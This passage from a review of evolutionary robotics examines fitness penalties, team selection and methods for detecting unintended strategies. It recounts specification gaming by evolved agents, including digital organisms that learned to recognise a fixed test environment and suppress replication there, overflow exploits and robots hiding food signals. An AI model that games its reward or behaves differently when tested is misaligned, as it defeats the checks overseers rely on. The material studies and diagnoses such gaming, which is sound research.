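Penalties can also protect the robot during evolution, because a collision on hardware, unlike one in simulation, can break the robot and end the experiment. Wahby and Hamann (2015), in *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success*, studied parallel parking, which forces a robot to go close to walls. Their robot was a small Lego car with a distance sensor on each of its four sides. NEAT evolved a neural network that chose one of seven steering angles and whether to drive forward, drive backward or stop.

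The fitness function added up errors E and squared the distance from a maximum error:

$$F=(E_{max}-E)^2$$

In simulation, E_max was 6 and the trial lasted 75 time steps, or 4.5 seconds. The errors were as follows, with distances in metres.

| Error term | When the robot pays it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Once, after which the trial ends | 0 to 3, varied by the researchers |
| Stopping | At each time step with the motor off | 0.2 |
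| Alignment | At each time step with more than 7 cm of space on the right | 0.1 × distance on the right |
| Off-centre position | At the end | 0.5 × imbalance between front and rear clearance |
| Final position | At the end | 2 × distance at the front, right and rear |

Without the stopping penalty, a robot could avoid every collision by never moving. But under the formula as printed, a robot that never moves scores higher than one with no error. The motionless robot accumulates an error of at least 75 × 0.2 = 15, which gives a fitness of at least (6 − 15)² = 81, compared with 36 for a robot with no error. The best controllers in simulation scored no more than about 20, so the program presumably capped the error or applied the penalty differently.

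Ending the trial at a collision can also weaken the penalty, because a crashed robot loses no further points for alignment or stopping errors. Suppose a robot has 50 time steps left and 30 cm of space on its right. It would lose 50 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5 points by driving on at that distance, so a crash with a 1-point penalty leaves it 0.5 points better off, provided it would have finished in an equally good position. The upright bonus had the opposite effect because a robot that fell early lost the bonus for the remaining time steps. Ending early benefits a robot that would mostly lose points in the remaining time steps. Deducting points for the time steps a crashed robot missed would remove that benefit.

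Wahby and Hamann tried eight collision penalties in simulation: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 2 and 3. They ran evolution 50 times with each penalty, using 30 controllers for 60 generations. Larger penalties reduced collisions, roughly linearly up to a penalty of 1, but the fitness of the best final controllers also tended to fall. The researchers judged that quality remained high up to a penalty of 1 and suffered above it. Even at 1, the safest penalty in that range, a run had over 400 collisions in its 1,800 trials, which they thought might be too many for some robots.

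Part of the drop in fitness could come from the scoring itself, because a collision penalty lowers a controller's score even if the robot behaves the same way. A controller that has an error of 2 and touches a wall scores 16 with no penalty and 9 with a penalty of 1. Wahby and Hamann report fitness and collisions for these runs but no separate measure of how well the robots parked, so the collision counts are more reliable than the claim that evolution became less effective.

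They then evolved controllers on the real car, with ten runs in each of three set-ups. A person put the car back at the start after every trial.

| Set-up | Collision penalty | Trials per run | Average collisions per run | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing into a 60 cm space | 0.4 | 150 | 81 | 54% |
| Reversing into a 45 cm space | 0.4 | 150 | 88 | 59% |
| Driving forward into a 45 cm space | 1 | 300 | 144 | 48% |

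Fitness rose in all three. The researchers considered the collision rate good because they influenced the behaviour only through the fitness function, and random controllers crash often. But they ran no real-robot experiment without the penalty, so these figures don't show how many collisions it prevented. The penalty can't protect the car in the first generation, because selection can remove a controller only after it has crashed.

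Other safeguards act before a collision. A designer can limit the robot's acceleration, but this excludes some efficient solutions. A designer can also add a separate program that monitors the sensors and stops the robot when a command looks dangerous. Wahby and Hamann point out that such a program needs reliable sensors with good coverage, which simple robots often lack.

### When doing nothing is cheapest

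A robot that does nothing usually incurs no penalty, so a large enough penalty on activity makes idling the best strategy, as the energy penalty could for the walking robots. An active controller with task score G and penalty C, multiplied by a weight w, outscores an idle one only while w is below G/C. That ratio changes as controllers improve. A finished gait with a score of 100 and a penalty of 20 beats idling at any weight below 5, but an early ancestor might score only 2 with the same penalty, and would then lose to idling at any weight above 0.1. With a weight of 1, the finished gait is still the best solution, but selection may remove the ancestors that would have led to it. A designer who tests the penalty only on a working gait will not see this problem.

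Penalties can also accidentally discourage the task itself. *Emergent Morphology*, an account of the jointed figures that Jeffrey Ventrella evolved for locomotion, reports that the figures often moved better by misusing their heads. Some swung the head wildly to shift their weight, and others used it as a foot. To prevent this, Ventrella rewarded figures for keeping the head high and penalized them for moving it or hitting the ground with it. The account describes the movement penalty as proportional to the length of the path that the head traced.

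A penalty on head movement also penalises walking, because the head of a figure that walks 3 m travels about 3 m even if it never wobbles. If the figure earns *a* points per metre of progress and loses *w* points per metre of head movement, no ordinary gait scores higher than standing still once *w* reaches *a*. Penalising only the head movement beyond the distance walked would not penalise a steady walker. According to the account, good weights for several terms are hard to choose and depend on the joints, the length of the trial and the physics.

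The same thing happens in software. Lehman and colleagues describe a version of GenProg in which the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use. Evolution produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping did not count as processor use.

One remedy is to penalise inactivity too, as the stopping penalties for the parking car and the soft-bodied robots did. Another is to penalise an action only above a set number. Wahby and Hamann did this with changes of steering or direction, so that their car could make the changes it needed without penalty. They allowed one change when it reversed into the short space and five when it drove in forward, because driving in forward requires the car to go forward and then back.

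### Costs on energy and complexity

The designer can also reduce the penalty while controllers are still poor. Revello and McCartney (2000), in *A cost term in an evolutionary robotics fitness function*, wanted to avoid needlessly complicated solutions when a robot's structure and controller evolve together. They scaled the penalty by the robot's progress towards its goal. It had the least influence at first, so that it would not restrict the search too much. As robots got further, it increasingly favoured those with fewer unneeded sensors and more efficient control programs. They report that the same general form of the penalty worked in simulated tasks of increasing difficulty.

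A simple formula with this property, though not necessarily theirs, is

$$F=p-wpC=p\,(1-wC)$$

where p is progress from 0 to 1. A robot that makes no progress scores zero whatever its cost. Any progress at all beats idling as long as wC is less than 1. Making the cost proportional to progress therefore amounts to multiplying the task score by an efficiency factor.

McHale and Husbands (2006), in *Incorporating Energy Expenditure into Evolutionary Robotics Fitness Measures*, used multiplication directly. Their simulated robot had to find one of 24 balls scattered around it and catch it in its jaws. The task score depended on how close a ball was to the robot's sensors at the end, averaged over ten attempts. They multiplied it by

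$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{(E-600)/150}}$$

where E is the energy the robot used. The factor is 0.98 for no energy, 0.88 for 300 units, 0.5 for 600 and 0.12 for 900. No ball lay straight ahead of the robot at the start, so an idle robot detected nothing and scored 0.98 × 0 = 0.

Without the energy factor, the fittest robots spun rapidly while spiralling outwards and ran into balls without looking for them. McHale and Husbands tested this by evolving more robots with their sensors switched off. The average task score was 0.849 without sensors and 0.842 with them. Robots that evolved with the energy factor reached a similar task score on little more than half the energy. The energy factor therefore removed this unintended strategy without making the robots idle.

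In a second experiment, the researchers reduced the number of balls to 18. In the condition with sensors, the robot now slowed its turning automatically when it detected a ball. They report these averages over five runs:

| Condition | Task score | Task score per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| No sensors, no energy factor | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| No sensors, energy factor | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| Sensors, energy factor | 0.89 | 6.03 |

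For the blind robots, saving energy meant catching fewer balls. McHale and Husbands suggest that energy penalties may encourage robots to use their sensors. The table is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because it includes no condition with sensors but without the energy factor. The improvement in the last row could come from the sensors and the automatic slowing alone.

Even when the penalty multiplies the task score, a robot can score higher by doing less of the task and using less energy. With this factor, a robot with a task score of 0.6 that uses 300 units gets 0.53, while one with 0.9 that uses 600 units gets 0.45. A designer who wants the task score to count for more has to make the penalty curve gentler or start the penalty at a higher energy level.

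Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, show how inactive robots can survive selection when energy is a separate objective instead of a factor. Their simulated robots had bricks and up to ten motorised joints, and body and controller evolved together. Robots were selected for speed alone in one experiment, and for both speed and the charge left in the battery in a second. Each robot in the second experiment started with 10 units of charge, slightly less than the 12 or so that the largest robots tended to use.

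The researchers expected smaller robots that were just as fast, or faster robots of the same size. After ten runs of 100 generations, the robots selected for both objectives had fewer joints on average, but their median speed was considerably lower. The median exaggerates the loss because this kind of selection is designed to keep slow robots with few joints as well as fast ones. Even so, few robots exceeded 7 cm/s, the speed the researchers had set as acceptable. Those that did had about as many joints as the fast robots from the speed-only experiment, and the difference was not significant.

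Some of the surviving bodies were piles of bricks with no joints. They could not move, so they finished with a full battery. No robot that moved could match their remaining charge, so no robot could beat them on both objectives. In a robot with a fixed body, a controller that never powers the joints would survive in the same way.

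## Individual and group scores in evolved robot teams

When several robots share an arena, the designer has to decide what earns points and whose points count. Selection can copy the robots with the best individual scores, or it can average each team's points and copy every member of the best teams. The two rules can favour different behaviour even when each event is worth the same number of points under both. A robot that gives up a few points to help its teammates falls behind them under the first rule, but under the second it may raise the whole team's average.

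### Food, poison and a blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, using simulated teams of ten robots in an arena 3 m across. The arena contained a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light that robots could see from anywhere, but a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one. A robot gained one point for each 50 ms cycle on the food's disc and lost one for each cycle on the poison's. Each team had ten one-minute trials per generation.

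Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not directly affect a robot's score. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food at once, and robots sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

The researchers varied both the level of selection and the relatedness of teammates. Under individual-level selection, the best 200 of the 1,000 robots became the parents of the next generation. Under colony-level selection, the parents were all 200 robots from the 20 best of the 100 teams. The teams consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The researchers ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations, starting from random genomes, and repeated everything with the blue lights disabled.

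| Team | Selection | What the blue light came to mark | Foraging compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Food in 12 runs, poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Individual | Food or poison, depending on the run | Better |
| Unrelated | Colony | Food or poison, depending on the run | Better |
| Unrelated | Individual | Places far from the food, in all 20 runs | Worse |

Floreano and colleagues measured the response to the light by placing a robot 50 cm from a stationary one with its light on and checking whether the first robot had moved closer after ten time steps. Among clones under colony selection, robots approached blue light in all 12 runs where it marked food and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked poison. Marking food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 against 197.0 for marking poison. A robot can signal for as long as it feeds, and its blue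 light stays visible when a crowd of feeding robots blocks the red light.

None of the eight poison-marking runs with clones under colony selection switched to the better system, marking food, in the last 200 generations. In a team that avoids blue, a robot that starts lighting up at the food drives its teammates away. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* makes the general point that a signal and the response to it have to evolve together, because either may be useless or harmful alone. Poison-marking was easier to abandon where it was weaker. Clones under colony selection signalled 82.3 per cent of the time when they detected poison. Clones under individual selection did so 18.3 per cent of the time, and three of their runs later switched to marking food. Unrelated robots under colony selection did so 24.0 per cent of the time, and one of their runs later switched.

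Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up away from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved first, because early robots flashed at random and gathered at the food, which made blue light most common there. A robot that lit up elsewhere could then draw competitors away, which the researchers call a deceptive strategy. Lehman and colleagues, in their collection of anecdotes, describe it more narrowly as signalling at the poison. A blue light beside the poison can therefore warn other robots or lure them, depending on how they respond to it.

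### When lighting up pays

To see why the four combinations differ, suppose a robot that lights up at the food loses c = 30 points through crowding, while each of its nine teammates gains b = 10 points by finding the food sooner.

| Team | Selection | Effect of a genome that signals |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Individual | The signaller's score falls by 30 |
| Unrelated | Colony | One signaller raises the team average by (90 − 30)/10 = 6 |
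| Clones | Individual | Each robot loses 30 by signalling and gains 90 from the others, a net gain of 60 |
| Clones | Colony | The team average rises by 60 |

Individual selection among unrelated robots works against signalling whenever c is above zero, regardless of the benefit b. In the other three cases, selection favours signalling if 9b is greater than c. Clones can evolve signalling without a group score because any robot that carries the genome for it has nine teammates that carry it too.

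With b = 3, the teammates gain only 27 points in total, and signalling loses under every rule. Crowding makes such cases likely because once eight robots are feeding, the team already earns the maximum of eight points per cycle, and a light that attracts a ninth robot adds nothing.

Biologists know the general condition as Hamilton's rule. Helping evolves if

$$rB>c$$

where r is the relatedness between helper and helped and B is the benefit to those helped. Here B is 90, so the condition holds for clones (r = 1) and fails for unrelated robots (r = 0). *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes experiments in which Waibel, Floreano and Keller tested the rule with small robots that pushed tokens to a nest. One robot could move a small token, but a large one needed several. When both kinds were present, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which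 earned each of them the most. Related robots cooperated on the large ones at the expense of their own scores, and the results matched Hamilton's rule quantitatively. When there were only large tokens, the robots evolved to push them together.

Selecting whole teams does not always produce the highest team score. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* predicts, in general terms, that a swarm will do better on the designer's objective the more closely individual interest matches the group's welfare. But in the food experiment with the lights disabled, unrelated robots under colony selection foraged worst of the four combinations. Floreano and colleagues attributed this to differences in how efficiently selection worked. One likely reason is that a team score does not distinguish good foragers from poor ones. If one good forager gets its team into the best 20, its nine poor teammates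 become parents too, while a good forager in a bad team leaves no descendants. The signaller in the example has the same problem, because selection rewards its nine silent teammates equally. Clones avoid it because all ten have the same genome.

### Robots that reveal the food by accident

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. They first made every robot light up at random, half the time, regardless of how it evolved to move. From the third generation on, blue light was significantly brighter near the food than elsewhere because robots that found the food stayed there. After generation 9, the robots were significantly attracted to the blue light.

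To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quadrants and ranked them by how much blue they contained. If the food lies in the q-th brightest quadrant for a share p_q of the time, the information is

$$I=\frac{H_{max}-H}{H_{max}},\qquad H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4}p_q\log p_q$$

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H_max is its value when all four quadrants are equally likely. I is 0 if the light provides no information about where the food is and 1 if it always reveals the food's direction.

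In the main experiment, the robots could evolve when to light up. They again began by lighting up about 50 per cent of the time everywhere, and the information measure I peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. This is roughly the value expected if the food lay in the brightest quadrant 52 per cent of the time, instead of the 25 per cent expected by chance, with the other three quadrants equally likely. But the light also attracted competitors, and selection began to favour robots that stayed dark at the food. I fell steeply until generation 46. From generation 53, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

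By the last ten generations, robots lit up only about 12 per cent of the time when near the food. Of these robots, 61.5 per cent never lit up there, and 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. The robots also remained slightly attracted to blue, at 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.2 when the light was random.

Mitri and colleagues explain that signalling did not vanish because the harm to a robot from emitting light depends on how other robots respond. When the others are strongly attracted to blue, they soon join a robot that lights up at the food. As lights near the food become rarer, blue becomes a less reliable sign of food, the attraction weakens, and an occasional light there does less harm. In the payoff example, c shrinks from 30 towards zero. Selection against signalling eventually becomes so weak that mutation restores it as fast as selection removes it.

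The evidence is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Selection against lighting up was stronger when robots responded more to blue, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. In another test, the researchers cut the mutation and crossover rates to a hundredth of their earlier values from generation 250. Signalling near the food fell from 12 to 8 per cent, as expected if mutation was maintaining it. The information did not fall significantly, because the robots also foraged better and crowded more densely around the food.

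Lehman and colleagues also report, as a personal communication, that some robots still lit up after finding food but then drove behind the food source, where others could not see the light. Neither paper reports this behaviour, and the anecdote includes no count of the robots that did it. If it was common, the published figures would understate how well the robots concealed the food, because the measure of signalling counts any robot on the food's disc with its light on, whether or not others can see the light. The index I would be less affected because it uses what the robots' cameras detected.

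### Adding a group term to a walking reward

A designer can also leave the individual reward in place and add a term for what the group does. Pagliuca and Vitanza (2024), in *Enhancing Aggregation in Locomotor Multi-Agent Systems*, wanted five of PyBullet's four-legged ants to walk to a target while staying together. They started with the redesigned ant reward from 2019 and removed its upright bonus of 0.01 so that the robots would not stand still. They then added a distance term for each robot i,

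$$D_i=\exp\!\left(-100\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}|1.5-d_{ij}|\right)$$

where d_ij is its distance in metres from robot j. Fitness was the average over the five robots, which all ran the same network. OpenAI-ES evolved that network in 30 separate runs.

The robots learned to walk but did not aggregate. Most teams roughly kept their starting cross formation, and some robots crossed paths. Pagliuca and Vitanza broke the score down by term and found that nearly all of it came from walking and almost none from the distance term. The robots also lost about 0.25 points per time step for joints at their limits, because they typically kept one leg stretched out for balance.

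The formula explains much of this. A robot whose distances are off by an average of 1 cm gets 0.37 from the distance term, and one that is off by 5 cm gets 0.007. Almost every formation therefore scores close to zero, so selection doesn't favor a team that is moving together over one that is moving apart. Five robots on flat ground also can't all be 1.5 m from each other. If two of them are, only two other points are 1.5 m from both, which leaves no place for the fifth. At most one robot at a time can have all four others at the right distance, so the term can add only about 0.2 per time step to the team's average, compared with about 2 from walking.

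Pagliuca and Vitanza conclude that the two objectives conflict and that the robots behave "egoistically". But combining clones with an averaged score produced the best communication in the food experiment, so the choice of whose points counted was not the obstacle. The objectives also need not conflict, since a team that walks in step keeps its spacing without losing progress. A more basic difficulty is that the network's 28 inputs described only the robot's own body and the direction of the target, so no robot could turn towards a teammate.

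Pagliuca, Trivisano and Vitanza (2025), in *How to Evolve Aggregation in Robotic Multi-Agent Systems*, corrected several of these problems. They gave each ant a camera that detected teammates up to 8 m away and used a much gentler distance term,

$$D_i=7\,e^{-\hat d_i^{\,2}/64}$$

where d̂ is the average deviation from the target distance. In the first half of evolution they rewarded only walking. In the second half they added the distance term and cut the reward for progress to a tenth, keeping some of it so that the robots would not lose the ability to walk.

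They first tried the new term on five wheeled robots in a walled arena, with no other objective and a target distance close to zero. These robots formed a compact group near the centre. (A score for closeness can still narrow the search, as *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) found when selection by fitness missed strategies that begin by following walls.)

The ants improved only slightly. In most cases the final formation still resembled the starting cross, though sometimes most of the team came together and sometimes it scattered. Dispersion, measured by the squared distances of the robots from the team's centre, rose during an episode to an average of 223, while two of the most cohesive teams finished at 86 and 97. Walking did improve. Some robots now used all four legs, and one gait resembled a horse's gallop. The researchers note that moving so fast makes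 it harder to stay together.

Average fitness rose from 1,655 before the change of reward to 4,445 at the end, but this is weak evidence of aggregation. The new term gives up to 7 points per time step, and a robot whose spacing is off by 6 m still gets about 4. Walking now adds only about 0.2, so the weight on progress can no longer be the main reason the ants fail to gather. The wheeled robots had advantages besides having one objective. They could signal with coloured lights, the walls of their 5 m square arena kept them within about 7 m of each other, and they evolved for 15 times as many time steps.

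Agents can also aggregate when the reward has no group term. Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, trained simulated foragers by reinforcement learning and rewarded each one only for the targets it found itself. The foragers could see each other but not the targets, which replenished. With a short visual range, they searched individually. Above a certain range, they switched sharply to a collective search and began to aggregate, although they were not rewarded for being close together.

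## How researchers detect a change of strategy

A fitness curve can't show whether a new reward term has changed the robots' strategy. The new score is on a different scale from the old one, and a robot may have raised it by walking better or by no longer walking. Researchers need other evidence, which can range from a few extra columns in a log file to a map of the gaits a robot is capable of.

### Logs and reference controllers

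The cheapest method is to record every term separately in every generation, along with a task measure that plays no part in selection. In a weighted sum, a change in fitness splits exactly into the contributions of the terms,

$$\Delta F=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta g_k$$

where g_k is the value of term k and w_k its weight. If fitness rises by 300 points and the upright bonus accounts for 290 of them, the robots have mainly learned to stay up. (For a product of nonzero factors, the same split works on the logarithms.) The separate record of metres walked is what exposed the motionless PyBullet robots, whose reward was high.

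A log can also show that a result is too good. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected it to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They created a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes treated it as zero. Zero force earned a perfect score for gentle braking, even though an aircraft can't stop without braking force. Anyone reading the force term separately would have seen this contradiction, which isn't visible in a log of the total score.

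Logs contain only what the designer thought to record. Comparing evolved controllers with a hand-written one partly compensates for this, because it requires no new measure. The designer writes a simple program that does the task, scores it with the same fitness function, and investigates any evolved controller that scores higher. For example, the Wankelmut agents that waited at the threshold outscored a program that solved the task.

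A score above the reference can also be legitimate. Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best one to take one step too many, but in one run an organism got a perfect score. According to Lehman and colleagues, it had evolved a step counter and stopped at the end. This solution is valid for that trail, though a fixed count would presumably fail on a longer one.

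Comparing a controller's score with the reference does not reveal an unwanted strategy that scores below it. A motionless PyBullet hopper, for example, scores well below a good walker, so its score looks like that of a mediocre walker.

### Changing the test

In post-evaluation, researchers test finished controllers in conditions they did not use during selection. The best change is one that would not affect the performance of a robot using the intended strategy. For example, if an agent is supposed to be reading its sensors, researchers can reverse the gradient.

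Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune found a shortcut in networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Each object's edibility was set at random in every generation, so the networks had to learn it during their lifetime from rewards and punishments. Some did very well with almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Lehman and colleagues explain that the experiment always alternated food and poison, so the networks could reverse whichever action had last been rewarded without identifying the object. Randomising the order solved the problem.

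Evolution can adapt to a test whose conditions are fixed. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main environment eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

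Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones. In response, the organisms only sometimes did the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

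His test decided which organisms survived, so it was part of selection. A post-evaluation also becomes part of selection, though more slowly, when a designer keeps adjusting the fitness function until the robots pass it. At least one set of test conditions should stay unused until the end.

Post-evaluation misses any shortcut that still works in the altered conditions. A poor result is also ambiguous, because a good gait may fail on a surface that is new to the robot.

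### Watching the robots and building them

Researchers discover some strategies only by watching the behavior. Jumping scores in Krčah's work rose nearly tenfold, but the scores did not reflect the fact that the creatures were turning upside down. Watching, unlike any measure, does not require researchers to guess beforehand what might go wrong.

Watching robots is slow, so researchers tend to watch only the best controllers, which may not be typical. A designer who wants to know how common a strategy is should watch a random sample of runs, without knowing which fitness function produced each one. Watching also doesn't show why a robot does something. Ellefsen's networks ate the right objects, but their lack of connections revealed their strategy.

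Testing on a real robot can expose gaits that depend on a fault in the simulator, such as the PyBullet humanoid's impossible jump. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors* (2024) describes moving two kinds of simulation-trained controller onto a real four-legged robot. The robot fell immediately with a standard layered network but walked with a network whose structure was based on animal neural circuits. A fall doesn't prove that the controller had exploited the simulator, because a sound gait can also fail if it is too sensitive to the differences in motors, friction and delays between the simulation and the laboratory.

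Evolution can also use quirks of real equipment. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. It worked less well when Thompson disabled elements that were not connected to the main circuit. Researchers therefore need to test a controller that evolved on one robot on a second robot of the same model.

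### Removing one term at a time

None of these methods identifies which term of the fitness function caused a change. To find out, the designer runs what machine-learning researchers call an ablation, evolving controllers with the full function and then with each term left out in turn, and repeating every version from many random starts. *Smart self-propelled particles* provides data with a similar structure, from experiments in which simulated agents evolved to explore a square arena without leaving it. The experiments used reference settings and three variants, one of which added a penalty for turning.

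Removing terms from the full score can reveal combinations that a designer would miss by adding terms one at a time. For example, the upright bonus and energy penalty together gave a motionless robot a higher score than a walking one. If either term had been removed, the walking robot would no longer have scored lower.

Removing one term at a time fails when two terms each produce the unwanted behaviour. If the energy penalty for walking exceeds the reward for it, and the upright bonus is also very large, the robot stands still even when either term is removed. The designer may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination would reveal the mistake, but five optional terms have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. At 20 runs each, that is 640 runs, against 120 for the full function and five single removals. A reasonable compromise is to remove pairs only when the single removals don't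 explain the behaviour.

Each version of the function has its own scale, so the designer has to test all the controllers on the same measures.

### Scoring controllers on functions they did not train on

Cross-scoring takes controllers that trained on one fitness function and scores them on another. Godin-Dubois and colleagues did this in April 2026 with a simulated four-legged robot called the spider, which has eight hinges and is built from low-cost modules. They used three fitness functions. The first rewards speed, measured as the distance the robot moves forward in each time step:

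$$R_{speed}(t)=x(t+1)-x(t)$$

The second rewards frugal movement. It comes from a widely used benchmark for a similar robot, the Gymnasium ant:

$$R_{frugal}(t)=V_x-0.5\,\lVert S\rVert-0.0005\,\lVert F\rVert$$

V_x is forward velocity, S is the list of eight control signals (each between −1 and 1), and F is the list of contact forces. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. A third function rewards a stable gait at a set speed:

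$$R_{stable}(t)=\tfrac58K(V_x,0.5,25)+\tfrac18K(V_y,0,5)+\tfrac18K(V_z,0,5)+\tfrac18K(z,0.2,0.002)$$

Here K(v, v̂, c) = exp(−c(v − v̂)²), which is 1 when v equals its target v̂ and decreases as v moves away from v̂ in either direction. The robot should move forward at 0.5 m/s, avoid moving sideways or up and down, and keep its body 20 cm high.

The researchers tested central pattern generators and layered networks as controllers. The central pattern generators, which are pairs of neurons that oscillate without any input, had 8 to 36 adjustable parameters. The layered networks ranged in size from one with no hidden neurons to networks with two hidden layers. The researchers evolved both kinds of controller with CMA-ES, using 10,000 ten-second trials per run. They also trained the layered networks with PPO for the equivalent 2 million time steps. Each condition had ten runs.

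| Controller and method | Trained on | Speed score | Frugal score | Stable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern generator, CMA-ES | Speed | 0.63 | 113.81 | 7.81 |
| | Frugal | 0.64 | 117.34 | 6.99 |
| | Stable | 0.25 | 42.78 | 11.22 |
| Layered network, CMA-ES | Speed | 0.90 | 86.02 | 7.89 |
| | Frugal | 0.55 | 80.78 | 7.01 |
| | Stable | 0.26 | 17.13 | 12.69 |
| Layered network, PPO | Speed | 0.93 | 97.69 | 6.98 |
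| | Frugal | 0.02 | −0.23 | 5.89 |
| | Stable | 0.31 | 31.27 | 11.19 |

This layout depends on an inference about the original table, which has two rows of function names above the cross-scores, in an order that is easy to misread. The upper name must be the scoring function, because otherwise a robot trained on the frugal score would have a speed score of 113.81, when the best robots trained for speed got 0.93. Godin-Dubois and colleagues seem to read the order the other way in at least one place, where they conclude that training for a stable gait with CMA-ES also helps on the other two functions. In the layout above, PPO's stable-trained networks are faster than either group from CMA-ES.

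The speed scores fit better as average speeds in metres per second than as distances. A trial has 200 time steps, so a robot that averages 0.63 m/s can get at most 200 × 0.63 = 126 on the frugal score, before penalties. As a further check, I calculated this limit for all nine rows, and no frugal score exceeds it.

Only the pattern generators did better on the frugal score when trained on it directly, and only slightly, although robots trained with its penalties should do better on it than robots that never encountered them. With PPO, networks trained for speed scored 97.69 on the frugal score, while those trained on it scored −0.23. With CMA-ES, the layered networks trained for speed also scored higher, by 86.02 to 80.78, but that gap is small and the paper reports no test of it.

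The frugal function is essentially the speed function plus two penalties, so this comparison also tests the effect of removing the penalties. The result means that the penalties obstructed the search. The PPO networks learned to move less even though a fast gait would have earned them almost 100 points more.

The reason is probably the size of the penalty for early controllers. A network that sends half-strength signals to all eight hinges has ‖S‖ = 1.41 and loses 0.71 points per time step, or 141 over the trial. If it hasn't yet learned to move forward, it gains nothing in return. A network that sends almost no signals loses almost nothing, so selection favours weak signals before a gait can develop. The speed score does not penalize wasted effort. By the time a speed-trained robot reaches 0.9 m/s, it has 180 points of progress, so it can lose half of them to the penalties and still be well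 ahead.

Godin-Dubois and colleagues likewise write that the penalty on large motions makes early learning harder. They add that pattern generators avoid the problem because they almost inevitably produce rhythmic movement. The penalty may affect PPO most because it also applies to the noise in PPO's control signals.

Cross-scoring also exposes a weakness in the stable function. The PPO networks that trained on the frugal score barely moved, with a speed of at most 0.02, but still scored 5.89 for stability. That is about half the score of PPO networks that trained for it. A motionless robot has no sideways or vertical speed, so it gets full marks on two terms. The height term, as printed, is so flat that a robot lying 10 cm too low loses only 0.002 per cent of it. Standing still therefore earns about three-eighths of the maximum. (The printed formula can't be exactly what the program used,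 because the height term alone would add up to 25 points over a trial and the best total is 12.69.)

Each figure in the table comes from whichever network size did best on that combination, so a row doesn't describe a single robot. The direct scores were also chosen by their median over runs, while the paper describes the cross-scores as the best performance. The two may not be quite the same statistic, so small differences between them mean little. Cross-scoring can only detect what at least one of the functions measures, so if every function rewards the same loophole, a robot that uses it will score well in every column.

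### Describing a gait in numbers

Two robots can get the same scores with entirely different movements. Researchers can measure these differences with a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what a robot did. Comparing genomes instead would not work. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) point out in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* that many different genomes can produce similar behaviour, and that a small change in a genome can alter behaviour substantially.

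For the spider robot, Godin-Dubois and colleagues recorded the position of each foot over time and fitted a wave to it:

$$f_i(t)=A_i\sin(\omega_i t+\phi_i)+c_i$$

For foot i, A is the size of the movement, ω is its frequency, φ is its timing relative to the other feet, and c is the position around which the foot moves. The four feet have four numbers each, or 16 in total. In a trot, for instance, the feet in each diagonal pair have the same φ, and the two pairs are half a cycle apart.

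The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the 16 dimensions to two, so that they could plot the controllers. This method finds the direction in which the controllers differ most, then the direction at right angles to it with the next largest differences. The researchers plotted each controller by its position along both. The two directions accounted for 25.6 and 22.8 per cent of the variation. The layered networks covered a larger area of the plot than the pattern generators, which suggests a wider range of gaits. But the plot leaves out more than half of the variation, so two points close together may still represent different gaits.

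The fitting can also introduce errors. If any of a fit's parameters was out of range, the researchers set all of them to zero, so that a foot at rest would not get absurdly large values. An irregular movement that fits no wave can therefore look the same as no movement. Two sets of parameters can also describe the same wave, because reversing the sign of A has the same effect as shifting φ by half a cycle. Unless the fitting program always chooses the same version, identical gaits can get very different parameters.

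Most descriptors are hand-picked for the task. Gomes and colleagues list several, such as the final location of a robot in a maze or which of seven light switches a robot activated. The risk is that the experimenter chooses measures that suit the expected strategy and leaves out the one that would reveal another. Their alternative derives the descriptor from a formal description of the task:

1. The experimenter lists the groups of things in the task, the properties of each that can change, and a way to measure distance.
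2. At every time step, the program computes the size of each group, the average state of its members, their average distance from one another, and the average distance between each pair of groups.
3. At the end of the trial, it keeps the mean and the final value of each of these features and adds the length of the trial.
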